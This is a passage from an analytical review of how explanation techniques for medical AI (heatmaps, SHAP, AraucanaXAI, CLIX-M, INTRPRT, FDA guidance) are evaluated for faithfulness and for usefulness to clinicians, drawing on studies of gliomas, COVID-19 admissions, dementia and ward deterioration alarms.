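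Jin and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the heatmaps being untruthful, but a perfectly truthful heatmap might fail too. If a model always bases its grade on the tumour and sometimes misreads it, a truthful heatmap will highlight the tumour every time and look equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong. Heatmaps can expose an error only when the model used the wrong part of the image. A developer who followed the guidelines strictly could therefore reject a technique because its heatmaps were truthful. In such a case, the doctor needs a statement of what the model detected in the tumour so that she can check it against the scan, and the neurosurgeons said this information was missing.

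### Thirty-five neurosurgeons grade gliomas

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), the team also tested whether a heatmap chosen for truthfulness improves decisions. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them residents, to grade 25 gliomas from MRI. The AI graded 22 of the 25 correctly.

To choose a heatmap method, the researchers reran the deletion test on all 16 techniques and picked SmoothGrad, which came first with a score of 0.33. On the five networks in the guidelines study, Guided Backpropagation had done slightly better than SmoothGrad, with both scoring around 0.5. The ranking therefore changed slightly even for a similar network trained on the same collection of scans.

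For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave a grade, which they could revise after seeing the AI's grade and again after seeing the heatmap. The table uses the published counts of decisions and separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. It leaves one scan out of the middle column. All 29 neurosurgeons who graded that scan called it high grade, as the AI did, and none changed their mind, but the official label was lower grade. Jin and colleagues suspect the label may be a mistake.

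| Condition | Correct when the AI was right (670 decisions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (60 decisions) | Published average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 86.0% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| With the AI's grade | 91.3% | 70.0% | 87.7% |
| With the grade and heatmap | 91.9% | 71.7% | 88.5% |

The AI's grade significantly improved average accuracy (p = 0.002), but adding the heatmap produced no significant further gain (p = 0.35). Neither condition was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 88.0 percent. The published averages somewhat overstate how much the AI helped, because they give each neurosurgeon equal weight, including four who stopped after two or three scans and got them all right with the AI's grade. When every decision counts equally and the disputed scan is included, the three averages are 82.5, 86.2 and 86.8 percent.

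After seeing the AI's grade, the neurosurgeons changed 44 decisions, always to agree with it. Thirty-six of these changes corrected errors and eight introduced new ones, all on the two undisputed scans that the AI got wrong. The heatmaps led to only 13 further changes, nine of them correct. On those two scans, the heatmaps produced a net gain of one correct decision, with accuracy rising from 70 to 77 percent on one and falling from 70 to 67 percent on the other.

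The heatmaps for those two scans did look somewhat suspicious. The neurosurgeons rated them 5.1 and 4.1 out of 10 for agreement with their own judgement, the fourth and third lowest ratings of the 25. But the two lowest ratings went to heatmaps for correct predictions. As with MSFI, the predicted grade is a complication, because both errors were lower-grade predictions, and heatmaps for lower-grade predictions averaged 5.1 against 6.6 for high-grade ones.

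The ratings are not very reliable. One resident gave all 25 heatmaps a 10, while one senior neurosurgeon gave an average of 1.0. The neurosurgeons also saw the AI's grade before rating the heatmaps, so they may have given lower ratings when they disagreed with the grade.

All five neurosurgeons interviewed found the heatmaps most useful when they disagreed with the AI. They rechecked the highlighted areas of the scan for anything they had missed, and usually kept their own answer if they found nothing. One could not tell whether a red area stood for dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, because a larger area of dead tissue was not highlighted. This neurosurgeon would have preferred a list of familiar signs, such as swelling or a second tumour, with a yes or no for each and a resulting probability. The interviews don't independently confirm the guidelines, since many of the same quotations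 appear in both papers.

The neurosurgeons did say that the heatmaps drew their attention to small secondary tumours they had overlooked while concentrating on the large one. Finding a second tumour could matter a lot to a surgeon planning an operation, but the experiment was poorly suited to detect this benefit because the finding counted only if it changed the grade from one category to the other.

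The study's design also made any effect of the heatmaps hard to detect. The neurosurgeons always saw the heatmaps last, after answering twice, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to change an answer at that point. The researchers had based the sample size on the effect of the AI's grade in a pilot study, and that effect was much larger than any the heatmaps were likely to have. The neurosurgeons also saw only the scans, without patient histories, and no radiologists enrolled.

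The experiment provides little evidence about whether truthfulness was the right criterion for choosing a heatmap, because everyone saw the same technique. SmoothGrad may have failed because it fell short of the team's own standards for clinical use, as the guidelines would predict, or because heatmaps are the wrong form for this task, however truthful they are. To test these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign neurosurgeons to see SmoothGrad, a technique with a deletion score near zero, or a written list of the features the model detected. If the two heatmap groups did equally well and the list group did better, developers would have good reason to put less effort into ranking heatmaps and more into finding another form of explanation.

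## Other clinical projects that combined both aims

The MRI team both scored its heatmaps and tested one of them with doctors. Few medical projects seem to do both, though it is hard to tell from the available reviews how few. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) examined 62 studies published since 2018. Sixteen measured the fidelity of their explanations, and 18 reported some clinical validation, such as physicians' feedback, a usability test or a pilot. The review doesn't report how many did both, but the number could be anything from 0 to 16, and would be about five if the two practices were unrelated.

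Even the separate counts are probably too high for the field as a whole. Abbas and colleagues rated each study on a ten-point checklist and excluded any that scored below five. Evaluating fidelity earned one point and involving clinicians or other users earned another, so studies that did neither were more likely to be excluded.

The review also reports that clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined an accurate model with a fidelity of at least 0.85 than in studies that did not score their explanations. This is weak evidence that better explanations increase trust. Only nine of the studies had clinicians rate their trust or agreement (a table in the review puts the number with trust scores or perception studies at 14), and they used different systems and people. The higher trust may also be due to the more accurate models alone.

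Two later reviews report similar findings. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, found that relatively few papers measured faithfulness or stability, and even fewer tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study of the disease that had thoroughly validated its explanations with clinicians. Two studies did compare their models with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation technique.

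### COVID-19 admissions in Pavia

The ALFABETO project built models to predict whether a COVID-19 patient at an emergency department in Pavia, Italy, should go to a ward or recover at home. The models use age, sex, breathing problems, other illnesses, two blood tests and five findings from a chest X-ray. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten doctors from the hospital compared three kinds of explanation:

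- A Bayesian network, which is an interpretable model that links the features and the outcome by probabilities.
- SHAP, applied to a more complex model.
- AraucanaXAI, applied to the same complex model. It generates artificial patients who resemble the real one, grows a decision tree that imitates the model on them, and turns the branch that the real patient follows into an if-then rule.

The researchers measured fidelity by checking how often each post-hoc explanation led to the same answer as the complex model. SHAP matched the model in all 50 cases and AraucanaXAI in 48. SHAP's result was almost guaranteed, because its scores add up to the model's output by design. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores can add up correctly and still not show how the model's output would change if a patient's values changed. A harder test would change each patient's values slightly and check whether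 the explanation still predicted the model's response.

These figures seem inconsistent with *Why did AI get this one wrong?* (Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AraucanaXAI and lists superior fidelity to the original model among its advantages. No technique can beat SHAP on the measure used in Pavia, so the claim makes more sense as a comparison with linear approximations such as LIME. A decision tree can follow a more complicated boundary than they can.

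Each doctor watched a training video and then reviewed ten real cases. For each explanation, the doctor rated two statements from 1 to 6, one about whether it was intuitively understandable and one about whether it helped with the decision. After seeing all three explanations for a case, the doctor said whether the prediction was right and which explanation suited it best.

SHAP got the best ratings. The five infectious disease specialists chose it in 72 percent of their evaluations, but the five emergency doctors chose it in only 44 percent, against 36 percent for AraucanaXAI. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud while answering, liked AraucanaXAI's trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. The two doctors who thought aloud took longer to read the trees, averaging more than 30 seconds on each, compared with 17 on a SHAP chart.

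Parimbelli and two other developers of AraucanaXAI were on the team that ran the survey, which makes their method's loss more credible. But the ranking could easily change with another ten doctors. The researchers gave the same ten cases to pairs of doctors with similar experience, one from each specialty, and no pair reached even moderate agreement in its ratings of any explanation. Among the more experienced doctors, SHAP led AraucanaXAI by only 48 to 44 percent.

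The Bayesian network came last on both statements, although it was the only one of the three that did not approximate another model. So quality and preference conflicted in this project for the interpretable model, but not between the two post-hoc techniques. The researchers think the doctors may have needed more training to read the network, and they conclude that SHAP and AraucanaXAI are the strong candidates. They reached that conclusion without weighing fidelity, and they had set no rule for how much it should count.

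The doctors agreed with the AI in 86 percent of their evaluations, although the researchers chose cases so that half of its predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72 percent of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, so some doctors who accepted one may have made a reasonable judgment about a borderline patient. The correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust before the errors began.

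The researchers suggest that the extra effort AraucanaXAI's trees require may keep doctors from relying too much on the AI. That is worth testing, but this survey could not do so because the doctors saw all three explanations before judging the prediction, so nobody can tell which one, if any, persuaded them. A hospital that chose SHAP on this evidence would know that doctors found the chart easy to read, but not whether it helped them catch mistakes.

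### Alzheimer's disease and a network of patients

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, evaluated explanations first with computed measures and then with experts. Their model, a graph convolutional network, represents each patient as a point in a network and links patients who have similar results on tests of memory, language and planning. It learns from each patient's 13 features and those of linked patients, and classifies patients as having normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. It classified 80 percent of the test set correctly.

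They designed a new attribution technique for it. The program hides one feature and records how far the probability of the predicted diagnosis falls:

effect of feature *i* = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without feature *i*)

If the model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of Alzheimer's disease, but 0.55 without her memory score, the memory score gets an importance of 0.25. Redundant features, such as two screening tests for dementia, are a problem here as they are in deletion tests, so the program can hide a whole group of features at once. It can also cut the patient's links to everyone with a particular diagnosis.

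The first computed measure was stability. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas took one patient with mild impairment, found the patients most similar to her, and recorded the gap between each feature's highest and lowest scores in that group. They repeated this with progressively wider groups and concluded that the explanations stayed stable.

The published numbers don't support this conclusion. A wider group contains everyone in the narrower one, so the gap can only stay the same or grow. But the gap for a genetic risk score fell from 1.0 in the narrowest group to 0.37 in the widest. In every group, one feature also has a gap of exactly 0 and another has a gap of exactly 1. The researchers most likely rescaled each group separately. If so, the numbers show which features varied most within a group, but not how stable the explanations were or whether they became less stable as the patients became less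 alike.

The other two measures compared the new technique with SHAP. The techniques' scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the diagnosis, and the new technique took 2.4 seconds per patient, compared with SHAP's 52.3. These results are a good reason to use it in place of SHAP when time is short, but they don't establish that either technique is faithful.

Eleven dementia experts in Sweden then took a two-part survey. In the first part, they diagnosed five patients themselves, then judged the model's answer and explanation. They accepted both in 71 percent of their responses, accepted only the answer in 14 percent, and rejected the answer in 15 percent.

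The experts could judge only whether the explanations were plausible, although Tekkesinoglu and Pudas treat the 71 percent as confirmation that they were correct. The experts' judgements also closely followed their own diagnoses. The model was right about all five patients. The experts made 12 wrong diagnoses, and in eight of those cases they still said the model was wrong after seeing the explanations. Rejections made up 15 percent of the 55 responses, which is also about eight, so apparently every rejection came from an expert who had misdiagnosed the patient.

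The second part was a forward simulation. The experts saw five new patients without explanations and predicted what the model would say. They were right 35 times out of 55, well above the third expected from guessing. But an expert could get most of these right by diagnosing the patient, and no group did the task without first seeing explanations. In three of the cases, some experts who correctly predicted the model's answer named brain imaging as a reason for it when the imaging had counted against it, so they had not learned how the model reached that answer.

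The survey could not have changed the choice of technique, because the experts never saw SHAP's explanations. It did reveal a problem with the model. Several experts objected that the model relied on age and sex, and one asked whether a patient had mild impairment because he was male. Patients with mild impairment were younger on average in this dataset, which may be why the model used age. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas propose asking experts how much weight each kind of data deserves and building those weights into the model.

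### A hospital alarm with conflicting explanations

A team at Australia's national science agency and a Brisbane hospital built a model that warns of deterioration in adult ward patients up to eight hours ahead. The 2022 paper on the model, *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, used Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP computes, to explain the model's alerts. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) then asked whether such explanations deserved clinicians' trust.

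The researchers could check explanations in an unusual way, because the hospital's system records which vital sign triggers the red flag when a patient deteriorates. They could see whether the top factor in an explanation was the vital sign that later triggered the flag. They compared SHAP with deep Taylor decomposition, which works back through a neural network and divides its output among the inputs.

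| Model and technique | Top factor was administrative, such as length of stay | Top factor matched the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 37% | 48% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 13% | 69% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 2.7% | 73% |

The middle column explains almost all of the difference in the last column. Length of stay is an administrative factor and can never match a trigger. When Brankovic and colleagues removed the cases where an administrative factor came first, the match rate rose to between 75 and 80 percent for all three.

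The recorded trigger is a fact about the patient and may not be what the model relied on. If the boosted trees relied on length of stay, an explanation that put it first was faithful but still counted as a mismatch. The test is best read as a measure of whether the explanation points a nurse to the right vital sign, which may well be what the nurse wants. It also needs a baseline, because if most red flags came from low oxygen, a chart that always listed oxygen first would do well regardless of the patient's data.

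The researchers also measured how often the explanations agreed. For the ward alarm, they report that the top factor was the same in 84 percent of cases, the top two in 20 percent and the top three in less than 3 percent. For a second model, which predicts whether a child will return to hospital within 30 days, agreement on the top factor was 55 percent.

The 84 percent agreement is hard to reconcile with the table. If one explanation puts an administrative factor first for 37 percent of patients and another does so for under 3 percent, they can agree on the top factor for at most about two-thirds of patients. Agreement also falls to 82 percent when the researchers count any measure of the same vital sign as a match, although a looser criterion should only raise it. The steep drop in agreement from one factor to three is probably more reliable, and it matters more for a screen that lists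 three factors.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Breathing rate, oxygen flow and oxygen saturation tend to change together, so lists with different entries can describe the same failing lungs. Brankovic and colleagues nevertheless concluded that no explanation should guide treatment until several methods agree, staff can change the listed factors, and changing them has the predicted effect on real patients. They still thought explanations could help a clinician who knew little about the patient. The 2024 journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, has the subtitle "Untrustworthy but could be useful".

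Deep Taylor decomposition's explanations matched the triggers most often, but they also varied most when the researchers retrained the network. Some of that variation may be faithful, since a retrained network can rely on different features. SHAP's explanations were more consistent but matched the triggers less often. The study had no rule for weighing matching against consistency, so it did not identify a best method.

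For the second step, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia. The interviews also contributed to the CLIX-M checklist. Participants saw a prototype of the alarm for two real patients, with two competing lists of three factors for each. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the second omitted it. For the other, both lists included the trigger but ranked it differently.

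Participants did not much mind the conflict, as long as the alarm itself was accurate. Twelve of the 14 treated the explanation as a prompt to examine the patient and consider everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision, and three warned that ambiguous factors would cause confusion. One senior doctor made both points. Six cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alarm seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

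This is reassuring only for situations like the two tested, where the alarm was correct and going to see the patient was the right response whichever list the clinician believed. Rahman and colleagues did not include a false alarm, where two conflicting lists might have made a clinician suspicious, or a patient whose treatment depended on which list was right. They recommend studying predictions that conflict with clinicians' own reasoning.

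They also conclude that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a system and less once they trust it. That is plausible, but none of the participants had used an AI alarm. Eleven had experience with simpler scoring software and three used paper charts, so the conclusion is a prediction of how they would behave.

The participants said what an explanation should contain, but they were not asked to choose between SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, and one nurse remarked that everyone already knows long-stay patients are at higher risk. These comments help interpret the benchmark. The boosted trees' explanations scored worst because they so often began with length of stay, which clinicians have little use for.

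### Ten doctors and a plot that never changes

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a more recent project, based on software for repeatedly training and checking medical models. Ten cardiologists and internists each reviewed three patients with four displays: a SHAP plot of the most important features overall, a SHAP chart for the individual patient, a LIME explanation, and counterfactual statements. They rated the overall SHAP plot 4.5 out of 5. They gave LIME 3.1 because it seemed too technical to use without training.

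On the computational side, the researchers report that the feature ranking was consistent across patient groups and agreed with clinical knowledge. This checks the model more than it compares techniques, so the project only partly combined the two aims. The project used a public dataset, and its ratings came from a review exercise rather than clinical work.

The winning display, the overall plot, is also a strange choice for the bedside because it is the same for every patient and can't help a doctor decide whether a particular patient's score is right. The doctors praised it for showing immediately what matters most, which is a good quality in a summary of a model. Ranking all four displays together would mean comparing answers to different questions. According to one of the counterfactual statements, lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce a patient's risk by 15 percent. This sounds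 like treatment advice but, like the diabetes example from Wachter and colleagues, it describes only the model.

### What happens when the two steps disagree

| Project | Quality measure | What clinicians did | Effect on the choice of technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | Same answer as the model | Rated three explanations | Preference decided it |
| Alzheimer's disease | Stability, similarity to SHAP, speed | Judged one explanation | None possible |
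| Hospital alarm | Match with triggers, agreement, consistency | Discussed two conflicting lists | Nobody asked them to choose |
| Reusable pipeline | Consistent ranking of features | Rated four displays | No technique scores to weigh against the ratings |

The Alzheimer's and alarm projects measured quality first. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) seem to have this order in mind in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, where they describe computed metrics as a way to select the best method regardless of what users need, and human studies as the way to adjust explanations to their audience. The order is efficient, but if only one technique is left after the first step, clinicians can comment on how it is presented but can't choose another. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas could have avoided this with little extra work by showing half of the experts SHAP.

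A team can ask clinicians what they need and still keep its original plan, as the MRI team did when it stayed with heatmaps. Clinicians and developers may also want different things. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a project with 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers cared most about interpreting the model, while the clinicians wanted clinically plausible explanations. SHAP could not fully satisfy both groups.

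The Pavia project collected evidence on both fidelity and doctors' preferences but did not combine the two, so preference decided the choice by default. Setting a minimum fidelity in advance would have been enough to settle how to weigh them. With a minimum of 90 percent, for example, both post-hoc techniques would have passed, and the doctors could have chosen freely between them, perhaps differently in the two departments. A better fidelity test could have changed the result, as could a survey that recorded which explanation helped doctors reject wrong predictions.

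A minimum score doesn't help when clinicians dislike an explanation because it accurately shows what the model uses. The dementia experts objected to age and sex, and the intensive care staff had no use for length of stay. A developer could satisfy both groups by switching to a technique that ranks those features lower, or by leaving them off the screen, but the model would still use them. If the clinicians are right that a feature should not drive the prediction, the developer has to change the model and run both evaluations again.

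## Checklists and staged evaluation procedures

Most of the clinical projects collected evidence on both explanation quality and clinicians' views but had no rule for combining the two. Several groups have written procedures that could provide such a rule. Some of these procedures put the tests in a fixed order, while others list what a developer should do or report.

### Four tests in a fixed order

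Miguel Lago and three colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) propose a series of tests in *Evaluating Explainability*. It is a research paper intended to start a discussion, not agency guidance, and no developer has to follow it. An explanation technique goes through four tests:

1. Consistency, or stability, for example when the patient moves slightly during imaging.
2. Plausibility, which the developer can measure by overlap with experts' outlines.
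3. Fidelity, or faithfulness. The developer can delete features, randomise the model, or apply the technique to a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the model's actual rules.
4. Usefulness. Medical professionals do the intended task with and without the explanation, which is useful if it makes them more accurate or faster.

Developers can run the first three tests on data they already have, whereas the last takes up doctors' time. Lago and colleagues therefore want a technique to pass all three before any doctor evaluates it. This assumes only that an explanation below some minimum quality can't be useful.

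They also want developers to publish the results on a scorecard that lists the intended users, the task, the model and any cases where the technique is known to fail. A technique can rank first on one dataset and last on another, so a hospital would need these details to judge whether the scores apply to its own software.

### The test on synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were artificial, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a network to find lesions with a 7 mm radius in fatty breasts, which it did perfectly (AUC of 1). They then tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

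They compared two heatmap techniques. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each removal changes the prediction. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant patterns from the network's internal maps of the image.

Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped significantly better with the lesions and scored better on fidelity. Masking the area that Eigen CAM highlighted most barely changed the network's accuracy, so that area probably had little effect on its predictions.

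The consistency results were less reassuring, because the heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the network's accuracy was stable. Under the proposed order, a developer should confirm consistency before testing plausibility. The researchers could not say whether either technique had passed, because they set no thresholds for any of the tests and left developers to set and justify them for each application. Not all of their changes to the images were small, either. In one published example, they rotated a mammogram by 50 degrees.

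Some of the fidelity evidence is hard to interpret. In the example of a high-fidelity heatmap, the researchers removed the most highlighted area. The heatmap changed a lot, which they take as a sign of fidelity, but the network's prediction did not change. In a deletion test, the unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap, because it suggests that the network did not rely on the highlighted area or could use other evidence instead.

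No doctor took part, so the demonstration can't show whether Ablation CAM would help anyone read a mammogram. The first three tests also don't assess how the software presents an explanation, which can matter a great deal. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues in which diagrams took people 140 percent longer to use, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. When the researchers added interactive arrows to the diagrams, response times fell by 30 percent and accuracy rose by 30 percent. A technique that does badly with doctors may therefore need only a better display.

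### When the model is at fault

The most questionable part of the order is putting plausibility before fidelity. Lago and colleagues argue that an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight, however closely it reflects the model, but they also give a good counterexample. A classifier might separate sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information would overlap poorly with the tumour but correctly show what the flawed classifier is doing.

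They conclude that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. That is sensible, but a technique that must pass both tests would still be rejected if it revealed a flaw in the model. The heatmaps that exposed the COVID-19 models' reliance on side markers would have failed at the second step, and a developer might then have blamed the heatmaps and kept the model.

The MRI guidelines from Jin and colleagues put faithfulness first. If a heatmap that has passed a good faithfulness test highlights a side marker, the developer has reason to suspect the model.

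Changing the order is not enough to solve the problem, though, as these invented scores show.

| Technique | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If a technique has to score at least 0.45 on both plausibility and faithfulness, only X passes, whichever test comes first. The order matters if the developer keeps a fixed number of techniques at each step. For example, she might keep the best two after the first test and the best one after the second. If she tests plausibility first, she keeps W and X and then chooses X. If she tests faithfulness first, she keeps Y and Z and then chooses Y.

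Jin and colleagues would object to that last choice as well, because they don't allow developers to select a technique by its plausibility. So the main disagreement is over whether an explanation should have to be plausible. If the model in the example is flawed, requiring plausibility favours X, which is only moderately faithful and may hide part of the fault.

There are still reasons to test plausibility early. Measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results, as they did on the glioma scans, so a developer who starts by relying on one may discard good techniques. If she has already ruled out shortcuts in the model by other means, a heatmap that misses a known lesion is more likely to indicate a flaw in the technique. Doctors may also ignore explanations that make no sense to them.

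These reasons support measuring plausibility early, but not rejecting techniques that score poorly on it. A computer can run both the plausibility and faithfulness tests, so once experts have outlined the lesions, the developer saves little by stopping after one. She would do better to run both on every technique and investigate the model whenever the more faithful explanations look wrong.

The mammogram demonstration could not settle the dispute because Ablation CAM scored best on both plausibility and fidelity. Researchers could use the same kind of synthetic images to create a case where the two conflict. They would add a small mark to every training image that contains a lesion, train a new network, and move the mark to confirm that the network relies on it. They could then see which techniques highlight the mark and whether each procedure would keep or reject those techniques.

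### Fourteen items and no total score

The Australian team behind the hospital alarm developed the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which has 14 items in four categories and no pass marks. Developers can use most items both while building the software and when evaluating it in a clinic.

| Category | Items | Who evaluates them |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanations are for | The developer states this |
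| Clinical attributes | Domain relevance, coherence, actionability | Clinicians |
| Decision attributes | Correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness, causal validity | Data scientists |
| Model attributes | Narrative reasoning, bias and fairness, troubleshooting, interpretation, limitations | Data scientists |

Interface designers can use the results to decide how to present explanations, and regulators can use the checklist to review the documentation.

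Clinicians rate each clinical attribute on a four-point scale, for example from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". The team recommends asking several experts, because their reasoning can vary, and analysing the ratings as ordered categories. It warns that the total of the three ratings is meaningful only as a general impression of usability, because each rating measures something different.

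For example, a clinician might rate length of stay 4 for relevance and 4 for coherence, but only 1 for actionability because she can't do anything about it. Its total of 9 is the same as that of a factor rated 3 on all three attributes, although she can act only on the second factor.

A more serious gap in the checklist is that none of the 14 items directly measures faithfulness. Under "correctness", data scientists calculate the share of explanations that match a ground truth. For images, the suggested measures are overlap and hit rate. A faithful explanation of a flawed model could therefore score badly on both correctness and coherence.

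Two of the model attributes might still reveal the flaw. For bias and fairness, data scientists check whether features such as age, race or length of stay have a disproportionate influence across all patients. For troubleshooting, they compare the main factors behind the model's right and wrong predictions. Both checks are useful, but they depend on explanations that reflect the model, and the checklist gives developers no direct way to confirm that they do.

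The team also advises developers to show clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables, and to offer others, such as length of stay, as optional context. This would keep the display short. But if length of stay was the main reason for a patient's score, a nurse who doesn't open the optional context would see only the lesser reasons. A brief note that other factors contributed more would reduce this problem.

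CLIX-M is better suited to reporting conflicts between results than to resolving them. In one of its examples, explanations agree with the ground truth only 40 percent of the time, but an expert considers the main factors clinically relevant. A developer who follows the checklist would report both results and still have to decide whether to use the explanations. The stated purpose should help with that decision, since the CLIX-M team accepts that the clinical attributes may not matter if the only aim is to find faults in the model.

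### Starting with the users

All these tests come after somebody has built an explanation. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should study the users before building one. It reviews 68 studies of medical imaging models designed to be transparent. None reported researching users' needs before building the model, only 30 specified who the users would be, and three evaluated the result with end users.

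Their INTRPRT guideline has six steps. The developer specifies the clinical task and its users, justifies the form of explanation, and explains how the model follows from that justification. She then decides how to present the information, reports the model's accuracy, and tests the explanation. The justification can rest on one of four levels of evidence:

- Level 0: the developer has not investigated the users.
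- Level 1: she has consulted them once, for example in a survey, but has not asked them to respond to her conclusions.
- Level 2: she relies on public evidence, such as clinical guidelines, an expert consensus or published studies of similar tools.
- Level 3: she has developed the explanation over repeated rounds of feedback from users.

On this scale, the fifteen interviews about the heart failure alarm would probably count as level 1, because the researchers consulted each clinician only once. Level 2 is realistic for a developer who has little access to doctors. For example, a mammography tool could follow the reporting system that radiologists already use. Level 2 is much harder to reach for tasks that doctors don't perform themselves, since no clinical guidelines exist for them.

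A developer at a higher level has a better basis for her design, but the design may still not work. Expert consensus counts as level 2, yet the panel convened by Kyrimi and colleagues rated interactivity as inessential and then often asked for it when shown actual explanations. Chen and colleagues therefore want developers to test the finished system even after extensive user research, partly because it may fail in ways the prototypes did not.

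That final test covers both aims of evaluation. The developer checks whether the explanation is technically correct, then whether it achieves its purpose with users, such as avoiding over-reliance. She also reports the model's accuracy on its own, to compare it with the accuracy of doctors who use the model. The guideline has no rule for an explanation that passes one part and fails the other.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most widely supported recommendations. In it, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in healthcare, two of which concern explainability. The first is that developers should work with end users to define the need and requirements for explanations. The second is that they should evaluate the explanations with end users, including whether the explanations are correct and how they affect the people using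 them.

The experts highly recommend defining the requirements, both for research projects and for tools intended for clinical use, but they rate evaluating the explanations as merely "recommended", even for clinical tools. Only three of the other 28 recommendations are rated that low for clinical tools. The experts do highly recommend evaluating a clinical tool's overall usefulness and safety. A developer could therefore follow every highly recommended practice without finding out whether the explanations help.

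The wording is also too general to help developers choose between SHAP and LIME. In an early round, Lekadir and colleagues dropped proposals that drew a lot of negative feedback, particularly ones that suggested specific methods. That probably made agreement easier and will help the recommendations stay current, but it leaves developers to find their own tests.

### What the FDA asks clinicians to be able to review

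The agency's actual advice on decision support is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding. Independent review by clinicians is the fourth of four criteria for exemption from regulation as a medical device, and its aim is that they rely mainly on their own judgement. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information the software needs, how to obtain it and why it is relevant
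- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

An explanation of a single prediction fits under the last item. FDA adds that it helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and that developers should avoid overloading them with information. But FDA does not name any explanation technique or include a test of faithfulness in its advice on this criterion. Developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". A developer who completed Lago and colleagues' scorecard would have useful evidence, but would not necessarily meet the criterion.

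One of the agency's examples is software that uses a patient's records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The software does not meet the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell what information it uses, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. A SHAP chart would help only with the key variables, and an unfaithful chart could show the wrong ones and still look adequate.

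Much medical AI could not qualify for the exemption, whatever explanation it gave. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so it is a device. This includes the MRI, X-ray and mammogram systems whose heatmaps researchers have studied most. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of its recommendations. The agency also notes that people are more likely to over-rely on automation when they have to act quickly.

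Its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis, predicts hospitalisation for heart failure, or uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration. Explaining a sepsis alarm's scores would therefore not exempt it from regulation, though its developer may have other good reasons to explain them.

The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA's examples give some indication. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

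### Do the procedures lead to better explanations?

None of these documents reports a test of whether developers who follow its procedure produce better explanations. Lago and colleagues showed that their first three tests are feasible. The CLIX-M team illustrated its checklist with hypothetical examples and plans to seek a wider expert consensus and test the checklist in the field. The review behind INTRPRT shows that developers rarely consult users, but it does not measure how much consulting them would improve explanations. FUTURE-AI is supported by expert agreement, which does not establish that each step makes much difference.

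The MRI team's experiment with neurosurgeons came closer to testing the guidelines, but it had no second heatmap technique for comparison, so it could not show whether the guidelines had led to a better choice.

To test a procedure directly, researchers could give several development teams the same model and budget and randomly assign half of them to follow it. They would then compare how well clinicians make decisions with each team's explanations, including when the model is wrong. This would be expensive because it needs enough teams as well as clinicians.

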